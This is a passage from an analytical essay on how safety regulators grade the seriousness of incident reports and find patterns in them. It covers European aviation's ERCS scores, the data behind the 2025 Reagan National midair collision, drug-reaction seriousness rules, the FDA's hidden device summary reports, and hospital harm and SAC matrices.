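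The regulation does not explain where the weights came from. They may well reflect good professional judgement, since the Commission developed the scheme with EASA and national safety analysts. But if the weights are meant literally, ten X1 occurrences, or a thousand X3 occurrences, are as bad as one collision between airliners. Those are claims about how often such encounters end in disaster, and it would be useful to compare them with accident data.

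### Whether raters agree

The most relevant reliability study is *Do experts agree when assessing risks?* (Karanikas and Kaspers, 2016), conducted at a large European airline. Ten accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate. In a separate exercise, the researchers used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and found that only four could serve reliably as experts.

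The investigators were not using ERCS, and ten people at one airline is a small sample. ERCS would probably remove some of their disagreement, because the size of the aircraft largely determines how many people could have died. But these professional accident investigators disagreed about the worst and the most credible outcome, which are the judgements that ERCS and ARMS analysts start from. Analysts with a two-line report and a long queue are unlikely to judge these outcomes much more consistently.

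A direct test would need few resources. Several authorities could score the same 200 reports separately and publish how often they agreed on the accident type, the stopping barrier and the colour. No such test of ERCS appears to have been published. In *Semi-quantitative Approach in Risk Assessment*, Carvalho and Melo make a similar complaint about the scoring methods that workplace safety practitioners use.

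### The general case against risk matrices

ERCS is a kind of risk matrix, a grid with severity on one side and likelihood on the other. Risk matrices are widely used in aviation but have a poor reputation among people who study risk. Regulators concede many of the faults. In ICAO's *Use of the Risk Matrix* (2023), a panel of safety specialists accepts that different users may give the same risk opposite ratings, that very different risks can get the same rating, and that a lower risk can be rated above a higher one.

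In the panel's example, which uses ICAO's standard five-by-five matrix, a frequent event with negligible consequences falls into the same middle band as a rare but hazardous one, although only the rare event calls for action. The panel also describes users who want a green result because it requires no action, so they "cook" the definitions or the data, or consider only a harmless consequence.

Part of the trouble is that people interpret words for likelihood differently. The software vendor Wolters Kluwer cites a 2009 study by Budescu and colleagues in which people understood "very likely" as anything from 43% to 99%. Wolters Kluwer also describes a centring bias, with 75% of the probability ratings in one analysis falling on the middle three of the five levels. If that is typical, a five-level scale works more like a three-level one.

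ERCS avoids some of these problems. The event has already happened, so nobody has to choose between "remote" and "improbable". Analysts consider named barriers instead, which gives a reviewer something specific to dispute. The colours also match the numerical values, with every red score worth at least 5,000, every yellow one between 50 and 1,000, and every green one 10 or less. A green occurrence therefore cannot outrank a yellow one, as it can in a badly designed matrix. But if the weights are wrong, the colours and values will both be wrong, even though they agree with each other.

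The procedure does not prevent an analyst from choosing a result first and then making the assumptions that produce it. An analyst who wants a yellow result for the encounter that the warning stopped only has to assume that a late recovery was still possible, and nobody could show from the report that she was wrong.

ICAO also lists a more fundamental limitation of the ARMS method. The method depends on a linear model of accidents, in which an event passes one barrier after another, and this conflicts with the systems view that accidents arise from interactions between parts. ERCS has the same structure. Adding up weights makes sense if the barriers fail for separate reasons, but one fault can disable several. When an aircraft's transponder stops working, for example, the controller's display may stop showing its altitude and other aircraft may get no collision warning about it. An analyst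 who counts the warning system as a remaining barrier when the transponder failure has disabled it will make the event look safer than it was.

### What regulators reply

ICAO's panel accepts that judging the remaining barriers in the ARMS method is partly subjective, but considers this far less subjective than estimating a likelihood in an ordinary risk matrix. It finds the results "useful and defendable" for decisions such as whether to investigate an event, provided the assessors are competent and people who know the operation are involved. This is plausible, but the panel offers no measurements of agreement between assessors to support it. The EU has a legal procedure for converting ARMS scores, but the panel notes that nobody has reviewed the method since 2010 and that the working group behind it no longer meets.

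For risk matrices in general, the panel recommends detailed definitions, trained users, teams instead of lone assessors, and a record of every assumption. Most of these take staff time. They are realistic for an airline with a few serious events a week, but much less so for an authority with a backlog of thousands of reports.

The EU's main safeguard is that the authority must review the classification in each report, amend it if necessary and endorse it. Figures on how often authorities amend scores, and in which direction, would be good evidence about disagreement, and authorities could collect them without a special study. Member states could have included these figures in their first reports on the use of ERCS, which were due to the Commission and EASA by 31 March 2026. EASA must also review the conversion procedures regularly.

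*Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (Poralla, 2026), written for an EASA audience, still listed both regulations among the EU's reporting rules in June 2026. EASA has so far been cautious about what the scores can support. In the foreword to its *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), EASA's director, Florian Guillermet, called the methodology "still quite new" and the data limited, and claimed only that the method already offers pointers to the areas of higher risk.

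## Finding recurring hazards across aviation reports

ERCS scores one occurrence at a time, but some hazards consist of events that look minor individually. One helicopter passing a few hundred feet below an airliner may not worry anyone if both crews saw each other, but several such passes a month over the same stretch of river should cause concern. To notice the pattern, someone has to collect the reports, group them by a shared feature and compare the groups.

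### Groups, rates and trends

The simplest way to group events is by place. After the 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, the FAA mapped encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters. The encounters clustered in several hotspots, including the collision site. Analysts can also group events by route. The FAA divided the helicopter routes around Washington into 13 segments and checked how often helicopters flew above the published altitude limit in each. The share of recorded positions above the limit ranged from 0% to 44%, so an average for the whole network would have hidden the worst segments. In the segment that includes the collision site, 260 of 523 flights exceeded the limit at least once.

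Other hazards, such as the oscillating winglets that one pilot reported to NASA, can occur wherever a particular aircraft type flies. Grouping reports by accident type, as in ERCS's key risk areas, brings together events in different places that could lead to the same kind of accident.

Incomplete data can make a grouping misleading. From April 2023 to March 2025, receivers on the ground recorded 366 cases within ten nautical miles of Reagan National in which a collision warning system told pilots to climb or descend. According to *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final accident report, a team at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of them. In 56 cases it was a helicopter, and nearly all of these belonged to law enforcement or medical transport operators. These figures probably understate how often military helicopters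 were involved, since they made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport. Many of them probably went unidentified because army crews often flew without broadcasting the signal that makes an aircraft easy to identify.

Dividing events by flights makes busy and quiet airports comparable, but it cannot correct for events missing from the data. From February 2020 to February 2025, pilots near Reagan National received 13.9 instructions to climb or descend from collision warning systems per 10,000 flights. The national average was 21.7, so the airport looked safer than average. But the systems do not give these instructions to aircraft descending below 900 feet, because too many would be false alarms. The rate therefore left out the most dangerous encounters, which were between jets about to land and helicopters that were supposed to stay below 200 feet beside the airport.

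Tracking a rate over time is a good way to notice a change, such as a new procedure that confuses pilots, but a poor way to find a hazard that has existed for decades. The FAA first published Washington's helicopter route chart in 1986 and had not significantly altered the routes' structure since 1991. If dangerous encounters had continued at a steady rate, a graph of that rate would have been flat.

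### Adding up ERCS scores

Counting events treats a harmless encounter and a near-disaster alike. The numerical values that the European Commission assigns to ERCS scores let authorities add up events of different seriousness. An occurrence scored X5 is worth 10 and one scored X2 is worth 10,000, so a thousand X5s equal one X2:

1,000 × 10 = 1 × 10,000

An X5 could involve two airliners that standard procedures kept apart, with every later barrier still in place. An X2 could involve two airliners that only a cockpit warning kept apart, with one weak barrier left. Every X5 is green and the X2 is red, so an authority that looked only at colours would act on the X2 and might store the X5s. The sum shows that a thousand minor events may deserve as much attention as one serious event. The Commission expects authorities to use green occurrences for deeper analysis, since they may add to the risk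 of other events.

But the result depends on the scale, which applies a factor of ten for each barrier point. X5 is three points from X2, so it takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 X5s to equal one X2. A different factor would change that number substantially, because the factor is cubed.

| Each barrier point divides the value by | X5s needed to equal one X2 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 125 |
| 10 (the Commission's choice) | 1,000 |
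| 20 | 8,000 |

With a divisor of 5 instead of 10, the thousand X5s would outweigh the X2 by eight to one, while a divisor of 20 would make the X2 outweigh them by the same ratio. An X2 ranks above an X5 with any of these divisors. The regulation gives no evidence that 10 is the right choice.

The sums also depend heavily on a few high scores. Changing one X2 to an X3 lowers the total by 9,000, as much as removing 900 X5s. A single assumption about a barrier can make that difference, as the encounter between two airliners in the previous section showed. An authority should therefore recalculate the total without the largest event and with other divisors before acting on it. If the same hazard still ranks first, the ranking is reasonably secure.

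Totals also grow with traffic. Suppose one airport has 1,000 X5s in 500,000 flights and another has 300 in 50,000. The first has the larger total risk, 10,000 against 3,000, but the second has three times as much risk per flight. The total is more useful for deciding where a remedy could prevent the most harm, while the rate is more useful for finding where something is unusually wrong.

The purpose of these totals in Europe is to compare key risk areas, such as runway collisions and loss of control. National authorities and EASA are then meant to concentrate on the same problems through the European Plan for Aviation Safety, the EU's common safety programme. The Commission's regulation does not set a formula for turning a total into a priority, or a threshold above which an authority must act. People still have to decide whether a remedy exists and is worth the cost. Leaving this to people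 is sensible because the totals depend so much on the scale, and EASA itself claims only that the scores offer pointers.

### The encounters near Reagan National

The collision on 29 January 2025 happened where helicopter Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. The route followed the east bank of the Potomac River, with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. In urgent recommendations that March, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at that altitude could have only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an aeroplane landing on the runway, and less if the helicopter strayed from the bank or the aeroplane came in low. The army helicopter was above the limit when it hit the jet at about 278 feet.

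Investigators found thousands of earlier encounters in two FAA systems that process radar and other tracking data. Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment (ARIA) searches for risky encounters. The Performance Data Analysis and Reporting System (PDARS) reconstructs flight paths, and the FAA uses it mainly to study efficiency.

| Data | Period | Aeroplane and helicopter within | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
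| ARIA, commercial flights near the airport | October 2021 to December 2024 | 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 |
| ARIA | Same | 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 210 |
| ARIA | Same | 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | 85 |
| PDARS, helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | January 2018 to February 2025 | 1,000 feet | 4,067 |
| PDARS | Same | 500 feet | 348 |

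Not all of the 15,214 encounters were near misses. The total includes the closer ARIA encounters in the next two rows, but in many of the others the helicopter pilot may have had the aeroplane in sight and passed it legally. Radar data do not show whether they did. There was one encounter for every 62 take-offs and landings, which shows how much the airport relied on pilots seeing each other. The 85 encounters with the least vertical separation are more alarming, although they happened only about once in 11,000 take-offs and landings.

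Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The NTSB says those 85 encounters were 0.004% of operations, but 85 out of 944,179 is 0.009%. It also gives an average of 5.6 PDARS encounters a month within 500 feet, but 348 encounters over the stated 86 months is about four a month. An average of 5.6 would be correct for 62 months, so perhaps two years of data were missing. Price, who led the NTSB's work on safety data, told the board that early and later estimates of close encounters had conflicted. The lack of a standard definition of "close" probably contributed to this.

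People had reported some of these encounters, but the reports were hard to find among all the others. Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 16,116 reports related to Reagan National through their companies' voluntary programmes, of which 85, or one in 190, described a close call with a helicopter. (The 85 in the table is a separate count.) Of the 172,518 mandatory reports controllers filed over 11 years, 90 described such events. Someone reading either set in order of arrival would have had little chance of noticing a pattern, but a search for helicopters would have found one.

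Adding up ERCS scores might have helped, but only if analysts made the right assumptions. Suppose an analyst scores the 85 ARIA encounters as possible collisions involving a regional jet, and assumes that the pilots saw each other in time in every case. If she also assumes that the warning systems and all later barriers remained, each encounter is rated S4, worth 50 points, for a total of 4,250. If she decides that warnings would not have worked so close to the ground, each is rated S2, worth 5,000 points, for a total of 425,000. An actual collision would be worth 500,000.

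Controllers had an alarm that worked at low altitude, but it often sounded when there was no real danger. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cited an estimate that 81% to 87% of such alarms are a nuisance. The alarm did sound 26 seconds before the DCA collision.

### Who had the data

Every organisation had some information, but access was very uneven. The FAA's main data-sharing programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), had more than 250 participants by 2024, including 45 airlines. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes identifying details from participants' reports and flight-recorder data, pools this information and returns summaries.

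| Organisation | What it had | What it lacked or did not use |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's air traffic branch | Radar data, controllers' reports and most other sources | Did not routinely combine radar encounters to look for patterns |
| ASIAS | Airline reports, flight-recorder data and access to ARIA | Did not actively monitor ARIA's distance data |
| PSA Airlines, which operated the jet | Its own reports and recorder data, plus ASIAS summaries | Had no access to ARIA or PDARS |
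| US Army | Its own near-miss database | Did not take part in ASIAS or monitor flight data for safety |

ASIAS analysts had identified some risk near two bridges by studying where a cockpit system instructed pilots to climb or descend. They could not see the same risk closer to the runway, where the system did not give those instructions. It still gave a milder warning there that another aircraft was near, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save those warnings.

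PSA reviewed ASIAS data every month, but the data were three to six months old when they arrived. The airline considered Reagan National one of its most complex airports, mainly because of incidents on the ground. Neither the airline nor the pilots' and controllers' unions had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters there.

### Where the process failed

A recurring hazard can persist because nobody collects the reports, nobody finds the pattern in them, or nobody acts on the pattern, and all three failures happened at Reagan National.

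The army had the most serious problem with collecting reports. Its near-miss database had 24 entries from October 2019 to February 2025, and none concerned the Washington airport. Pilots in the brigade that flew the accident helicopter had filed no hazard reports in the preceding year. Homendy writes that investigators found no sign of a punitive climate in these units, so fear of punishment may not explain the lack of reports. Some pilots may not have known that anything had happened. If a helicopter without a collision warning system triggers an alarm in an airliner, only the airliner's crew hear it. The FAA had no established process for telling the helicopter's operator afterwards.

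The FAA had collected plenty of data but did not recognise the pattern. When aircraft come within 8.33 nautical miles of each other horizontally, ARIA calculates a risk index from their distance, predicted closest distance and closing speed. It sends the riskiest encounters to quality assurance staff. From June 2022 to May 2025 it sent them 874 encounters from the area around Reagan National. Staff classified none as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers had reported several close calls.

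The reviewers judged encounters subjectively and mostly considered whether anyone had broken the rules. Checking for violations does not reveal hazards that the rules permit. For example, a helicopter pilot who had agreed to keep a jet in sight could pass close to it while following every procedure. Reviewers also did not normally check the voluntary reports. In 2022 the FAA introduced a process for analysing encounters individually and in combination, but withdrew it for revision after three months. It was still not in use nationwide when the NTSB completed its report in January 2026.

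Controllers at the airport found the pattern. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the approach to runway 33. One member remembered being told that the route had to stay for reasons of government continuity or security. The NTSB could not obtain records of the proposal or any reply, so this account relies on the members' recollections.

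There is better evidence for what happened to a later proposal. In 2022 the group asked the FAA to mark three hotspots on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The group had found them by reviewing the same kind of ARIA encounters that the quality assurance staff received. The manager of the FAA's charting office confirmed that her office received the request in 2023. The FAA adopted the group's changes to helicopter zones, which responded to noise complaints, but refused to add the hotspots because charting rules used that term only for hazards on the ground.

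The failure to respond seems to me the most serious of the three. Better reporting by the army would have added evidence, but local controllers had already warned the FAA about the exact location. Marking the location on a chart might not have prevented the accident, because the route would have stayed the same. Still, the FAA rejected the warning over terminology, and an organisation that does that is unlikely to make good use of more data.

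The NTSB similarly found that the FAA's air traffic branch knew of the collision risk and "had multiple opportunities to identify" it, but that its analysis and risk assessment failed. The probable cause includes the route's location and the FAA's failures to review data and act on recommendations. FAA rules required an annual review of the helicopter chart, but the agency could not produce records of any such review.

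The Board attributed the accident partly to poor use of data. It also blamed excessive reliance on pilots seeing each other, the workload in the control tower, and the army's failure to make pilots aware of errors in their altimeters. The helicopter's crew probably saw a reading about 100 feet below their true altitude.

### What the FAA changed

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the accident and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025. It also stopped using runway 33 and another runway during certain helicopter operations. By January 2026 it had removed all of Routes 4 and 6 and added cautionary areas to the Washington chart to mark places where helicopters and aeroplanes often fly close together. These cautionary areas resemble the hotspots the FAA had refused to add in 2023.

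The agency also searched for similar hazards elsewhere, and in April 2025 it published an analysis of American airports with charted helicopter routes, using flight tracks, cockpit warnings and reports of near collisions. Analysts counted encounters that met set criteria, such as the distance between the aircraft or the time left before they would meet, instead of asking reviewers whether an encounter seemed dangerous. They found hazards along the routes and proposed remedies for the most urgent. The analysis left out Reagan National, which the FAA said it would examine separately. In January 2026 the agency said it had done so, but the NTSB had not received the results.

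The FAA then audited all its helicopter charts and aimed to finish the necessary updates by 29 October 2026. It also announced a single safety management system for the whole agency to replace the separate systems in its branches.

The NTSB also recommended an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of such encounters, so that airlines, helicopter operators and researchers could look for hotspots themselves. It wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a close encounter while the data are still available. There is a little evidence that notification would help, as one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had triggered warnings in airliners.

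Evidence that the FAA's own changes have worked is harder to find. The NTSB's account of them lists new charts, audits and plans, but gives no count of encounters since then. Removing the route almost certainly reduced the risk at the collision site, because helicopters no longer routinely pass under that approach. It is less clear whether the risk has fallen across the area or partly moved elsewhere.

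The FAA could investigate this with data it already has. It would need to count encounters within 500 feet everywhere around the airport, because a count limited to Route 4 would fall to zero once the route disappeared. It would also have to divide that count by the number of helicopter flights, since fewer flights would reduce encounters even if each remaining flight were as dangerous as before.

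## Seriousness rules for medicines, devices and hospital incidents

Medicines regulators use simpler criteria than ERCS to classify reports. A suspected drug reaction is serious if it matches any outcome on a short list. Assessors don't have to estimate how many people could have died or which barriers were left, so a trained assistant can usually sort a report in minutes and an inspector can check the result years later. Hospitals and device regulators use similar rules, each with its own complications.

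### Serious and unexpected reactions

Under the international definition, a reaction is serious if it:

- causes death
- threatens the patient's life
- puts the patient in hospital or prolongs a stay there
- causes persistent or significant disability
- causes a birth defect
- is medically important for another reason

"Serious" and "severe" have different meanings here. A mild rash is serious if a cautious doctor admits the patient overnight, while a severe headache that passes by the evening usually is not. Whether a reaction counts as serious therefore depends partly on how readily local doctors admit patients.

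"Life-threatening" means that the patient was in danger of dying at the time, not that a more severe reaction could have been fatal. ERCS, by contrast, does consider how much worse an event could have been. The medicines rules take account of potential harm mainly through their last criterion, which covers cases such as an attack of breathlessness that an emergency department treats without admitting the patient.

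Regulators also ask whether a reaction is unexpected, meaning that its nature, severity or outcome does not match the official product information. If that information mentions only raised liver enzymes, liver failure is unexpected. American companies must report reactions that are both serious and unexpected within 15 days, and can put most others in periodic reports. The EU requires reports of all serious reactions to marketed medicines within 15 days, expected or not, but still considers unexpectedness in clinical trials. In 2025 trial sponsors sent EudraVigilance 169,724 reports of suspected unexpected serious reactions, covering 49,167 cases.

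Sorting reports by expectedness is a sensible way to find new kinds of harm, but it does little to show when a known harm has become more common, because a listed reaction counts as expected however often it is reported.

### What the deadlines achieve

Senders have 90 days to report non-serious reactions that occur in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The 90 days run from the date the sender receives its latest information about the case. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes how often senders report on time.

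| Sender | Reports in 2025 | Serious, on time (15 days) | Non-serious, on time (90 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,526,106 | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| National authorities | 239,475 | 86.0% | 70.7% |

Both groups missed the long deadline more often than the short one, even though it was six times as long. This would be expected if staff deal with serious reports first and let the others wait, which is the purpose of the rule. In December 2025 the agency began sending every organisation automatic notices about its compliance.

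These figures show that a rule is easy to audit, but they measure only whether companies report on time. A company that puts a reaction in the wrong class and reports it on day 14 still counts as compliant.

The serious class is also very large. If the table in EMA's annual report is right, 1.33 million reports, or 75% of the 2025 total, were serious. The table shows non-serious reports rising from 415,462 to 435,085 in 2025, but the report's text says they fell by 5%. The serious share is high partly because the rules don't require companies to send non-serious reports from outside the EEA. Within the EEA, the share could be as low as 32%, if every non-serious report came from there.

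The "serious" category receives more than a million reports a year, too many for it to help an expert decide what to read on a given day. Companies have little reason to keep it small, because they risk a penalty for sending a serious report late but normally risk nothing for calling a doubtful one serious.

### A list of 62 conditions and a list of thousands

European regulators use two lists of medical conditions to sort reports more consistently. The longer one, of important medical events, helps staff decide whether a reaction is serious. For example, it includes all malignant tumours but leaves out benign ones and cysts (Mezher, 2016, *EMA Releases List of Medical Events for Pharmacovigilance Monitoring*). The list had 7,525 terms in January 2023, so it can do little to reduce the number of reports in the queue.

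The shorter list contains designated medical events, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. It had 62 items when EMA published it in 2016, including anaphylactic shock, blindness, liver failure and pancreatitis. EMA's *Signal management* calls the list a safety net, because regulators give these reports special attention regardless of statistical results. A few cases of liver failure after a new drug should get an expert's attention even if the database has too few reports for a statistical test.

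The list deliberately leaves out conditions that are common in the general population. This keeps it short, but means it can't be used to detect a drug that makes heart attacks somewhat more frequent. Detecting that kind of harm requires comparing the drug with others, preferably with data on exposure.

If designated events got priority in practice, signals about them should need fewer reports and appear sooner. The signals that regulators, companies and researchers worldwide communicated between 1986 and 2020 give only slight evidence that designated events needed fewer reports, and almost none that their signals appeared sooner.

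| | Designated medical events | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 919 | 3,601 |
| Median number of reports behind a signal | 15 | 20 |
| Median completeness of those reports (0 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Median time from first report to communication | About 9 years | About 9 years |
| The same, if reports were well documented | 2 years | 3 years |

The difference in the number of reports is small. If one signal were picked at random from each group, the designated one would have fewer reports about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Fifteen reports is also a lot for conditions that are supposed to stand out after only a few.

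This is weak evidence against the list, though, because EMA published it in 2016, when most of the period was over. Many of the signals also came from organisations outside Europe that had no reason to use it. The figures do show that grave, typically drug-related conditions did not receive earlier attention merely because they were grave. A fair test of the list would use only European signals and compare the years before and after regulators adopted it.

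In the last row of the table, signals based on well-documented reports took two or three years to appear, instead of eight to ten. A report scores high on completeness if it gives details such as the patient's age and sex, the dose, the time until the reaction began and the outcome. Some of the gap may arise because a dramatic reaction can prompt both a careful report and a quick response. But the gap also suggests that a phone call to get a missing date may speed up detection as much as prioritising the report.

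### Device reports that the public could not see

The FDA applied the idea of expectedness to medical devices and took it much further. From 1997 it let manufacturers apply for exemptions to report well-known problems in batches, usually every quarter, instead of individually. This was called alternative summary reporting.

The reason was workload. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* (2019) quotes Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped start the programme. About 15 staff were reviewing thousands of reports a month, many so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, they could look for new problems and sudden rises in old ones. Kessler's argument is a good one, because 15 people who have to read the same story 500 times have less time for the report that is different.

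Between 1997 and 2019 the agency granted 108 exemptions. Manufacturers still had to report each death individually, except for some sudden deaths among patients with certain heart valves implanted at least five years earlier. They could report serious injuries in the spreadsheets, which had columns for the date, the model and codes for the problem. There was no column for a narrative, so reviewers could count events but not read what had happened.

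The spreadsheets were also missing from MAUDE, the public database, and this caused most of the harm. Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, malfunctioned so often that they were an obvious candidate for an exemption. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the FDA's internal database received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an appendix operation and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

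Comparisons of staplers in MAUDE therefore reflected differences in exemptions as much as differences between devices. Ending an exemption distorted the data in the other direction. After the device maker Medtronic lost its exemption, its public reports about staples, as distinct from staplers, rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, which would have looked alarming to anyone who did not know about the rule change.

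The FDA had the stapler reports all along, so the problem was not simply a failure to collect data. It began a review of stapler safety soon after KFF Health News published its investigation in March 2019, and tightened its oversight of the devices in 2021. The timing does not prove that publicity caused the review, but it suggests that "well known" had come to mean "known to the FDA", and that surgeons, engineers and journalists might have pressed for action earlier if they had seen the numbers.

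### How the exemptions ended and what replaced them

The agency had started to withdraw exemptions in 2017 and made the remaining companies file a public companion report with each quarter's total. Even so, KFF Health News' *FDA To End Program That Hid Millions Of Reports* (2019) found that the agency accepted more than 190,000 injury reports through the hidden route in the first nine months of 2018. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, announced the formal end of the programme in June 2019. According to his *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, 13 manufacturers still had exemptions, for dental implants, implanted defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes.

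The FDA also released the old reports, more than six million records, which changed what was known about some products. According to *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, companies had reported more than 350,000 apparent injuries from breast implants in summary form.

The replacement, FDA's *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*, began in 2018 and separates reports by seriousness in a better way. Manufacturers can summarise malfunctions every quarter, but they must still report each death or serious injury individually. The summaries are public, and a company must file a separate one for each combination of brand, model and problem. Most of the two million or more device reports a year concern malfunctions, so summarising them can save a good deal of work, as MedTech Dive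 explains.

Summary reports still make the number of records a misleading count of events. If one model of pump stops without warning 40 times in a quarter and displays the wrong dose 12 times, the manufacturer can file two summary reports, one for each problem. A researcher who counts records will find 2 events instead of 52, unless they use the field that gives the total for each report.

The programme also depends on the distinction between a malfunction and an injury. A pump that stops while a nurse is standing next to it may harm nobody, but the same fault at night may kill the patient. The first event can go into a quarterly total even though it has the same cause, and the manufacturer could learn from it before a patient is harmed.

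Other exemptions survived the 2019 announcement, including one that let manufacturers bundle injuries alleged in lawsuits. A maker of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports sagging organs, could file one injury report and attach a spreadsheet of as many as 1,175 patients. Eight mesh makers reported nearly 12,000 injuries this way in 2017. FDA officials later showed an expert panel on mesh 476 events from that year and did not mention the 12,000. The agency said the lawsuit reports had too little detail to help answer the panel's question. That may be true, but it is partly because the agency let companies leave the detail out.

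Summary reports are still poor in quality. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) gives more results from the *BMJ* study that found the practice continuing under unpublished exemptions. In 57% of the summary reports, the manufacturer described an event with no identified problem in the device or its use, and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" as the device problem. The FDA's new database will not fix this by itself, because its launch did not change the duty to report (Morgan Lewis, *Adverse Events Centralized*, 2026).

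### Harm grades and sentinel events

Hospitals have to sort a wider range of events, from a missed tablet to an operation on the wrong patient. Most hospitals start by grading the harm. New Zealand's 2012 scale graded it as minimal, minor, moderate, major or severe, where severe meant death or a permanent severe loss of function. England's national database also used five grades, from no harm to death.

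Some events bypass the grades. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, uses the term "sentinel event" for one that reaches a patient and causes death, permanent harm or severe harm. The term also covers certain named events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. The Commission expects the hospital to complete a thorough analysis within 45 working days. As with the list of designated medical events, naming events in advance means that nobody has to argue about whether surgery on the wrong knee caused "moderate" or "major" harm.

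Events that could have been much worse are difficult to grade. New Zealand's Health Quality and Safety Commission told hospitals in its *SAC Matrix* (2012) to grade an adverse event by its actual outcome and a near miss by its most likely potential outcome. Its later guide, *Hospital and specialist services Severity Assessment Code (SAC) examples 2023* (2023), bases the final grade on the harm the patient experienced, not on how much the hospital could learn. It also requires hospitals to consider what patients and their families say.

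Judging seriousness by outcome is a reasonable way to measure harm, and it prevents a hospital from classifying a patient's injury as minor because it was expected. It is less suitable for deciding what to investigate, because the outcome can depend on luck and may not reflect how dangerous the hazard was.

### The Veterans Affairs matrix

At hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), staff rate the severity of an event and estimate how often such events happen at their hospital. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix* combines the two into a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 3 (highest).

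| Probability | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (several times a year) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional (several times in 1 to 2 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon (sometime in 2 to 5 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote (sometime in 5 to 30 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The VA uses the score to decide whether staff must carry out a root cause analysis, a structured investigation into why an event happened and how to prevent another.

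The bottom three rows are identical, so probability changes the score only when an event is frequent and its severity is major or moderate. Catastrophic events always score 3 and minor ones always score 1. The matrix is therefore a severity scale with a small correction for frequent events. This is probably a strength, because the VA admits that the probability will sometimes be "your best educated guess", and a wrong guess between occasional and remote does not change the score.

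Priority therefore has to depend almost entirely on severity, and so on which kind of severity the hospital means. *How to Use a Safety Assessment Code Matrix*, from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety, works through a case. While nurses were washing a patient in a shower room, he slid off his chair and hit his face, hip and shoulder. X-rays showed no fracture, and his neurological checks were normal. The evaluator rated the probability as "occasional".

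| Basis for the score | Severity | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the patient | Minor | Occasional | 1 |
| What a similar fall could have done | Catastrophic | Occasional | 3 |

The hospital can just file the report if it uses the first basis, but has to find out why the patient slid off if it uses the second. The Center recommends using the higher of the two severities, so the fall gets a 3.

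The VA's own instructions are less clear about this case. Under them, staff score an actual adverse event by the patient's condition, and a close call (the VA's term for a near miss) by the most likely worst case. A fall in which a man hits his face on the floor but isn't injured could count as either. Betsy Lehman Center's *Safety assessment code matrix* repeats this distinction in its general instructions, but its example departs from it. Two careful hospitals could therefore follow the same guidance and give this fall opposite scores.

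Scoring by potential severity finds hazards before they kill someone, and American guidance on investigations, the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2*, also favours choosing events by risk instead of harm. The drawback is the number of events to score and investigate. Almost any fall by a frail patient could be fatal, so a hospital that took the Center's example literally might score nearly every fall as 3. PSQH's *Healthcare FMEA in the Veterans Health Administration* says close calls are 3 to 300 times as common as adverse events. A hospital with 100 adverse events a year could therefore have 300 to 30,000 close calls to score, and at the higher figure it could not do a root cause analysis of even a tenth of them.

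The phrase "most likely worst case" is meant to prevent this, but the most likely outcome and the worst one can be very different. The most likely result of a fall in the shower is a bruise, and the worst is death. As with ERCS, the score depends on how the evaluator weighs the two, but the matrix has no barrier count through which she would have to show her reasoning.

### Harm that never got a grade

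All these rules depend on somebody having recorded the event. In July 2025 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, which tested whether hospitals do this. It used events identified in an earlier study, HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, which had estimated how many hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, came to harm in October 2018. The investigators could therefore ask the hospitals whether they had recorded those specific events.

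Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the earlier study found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and that 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events. The hospitals had failed to capture 49% of the 266 in any incident reporting or surveillance system. They had captured 94 events, or 35%, and their answers on the other 16% were unclear.

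In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. In another 18%, recording such events was not standard practice at the hospital. The inspector general blamed narrow definitions of harm. Staff often regard a known complication of surgery as part of the treatment, much as a regulator regards a listed reaction as expected.

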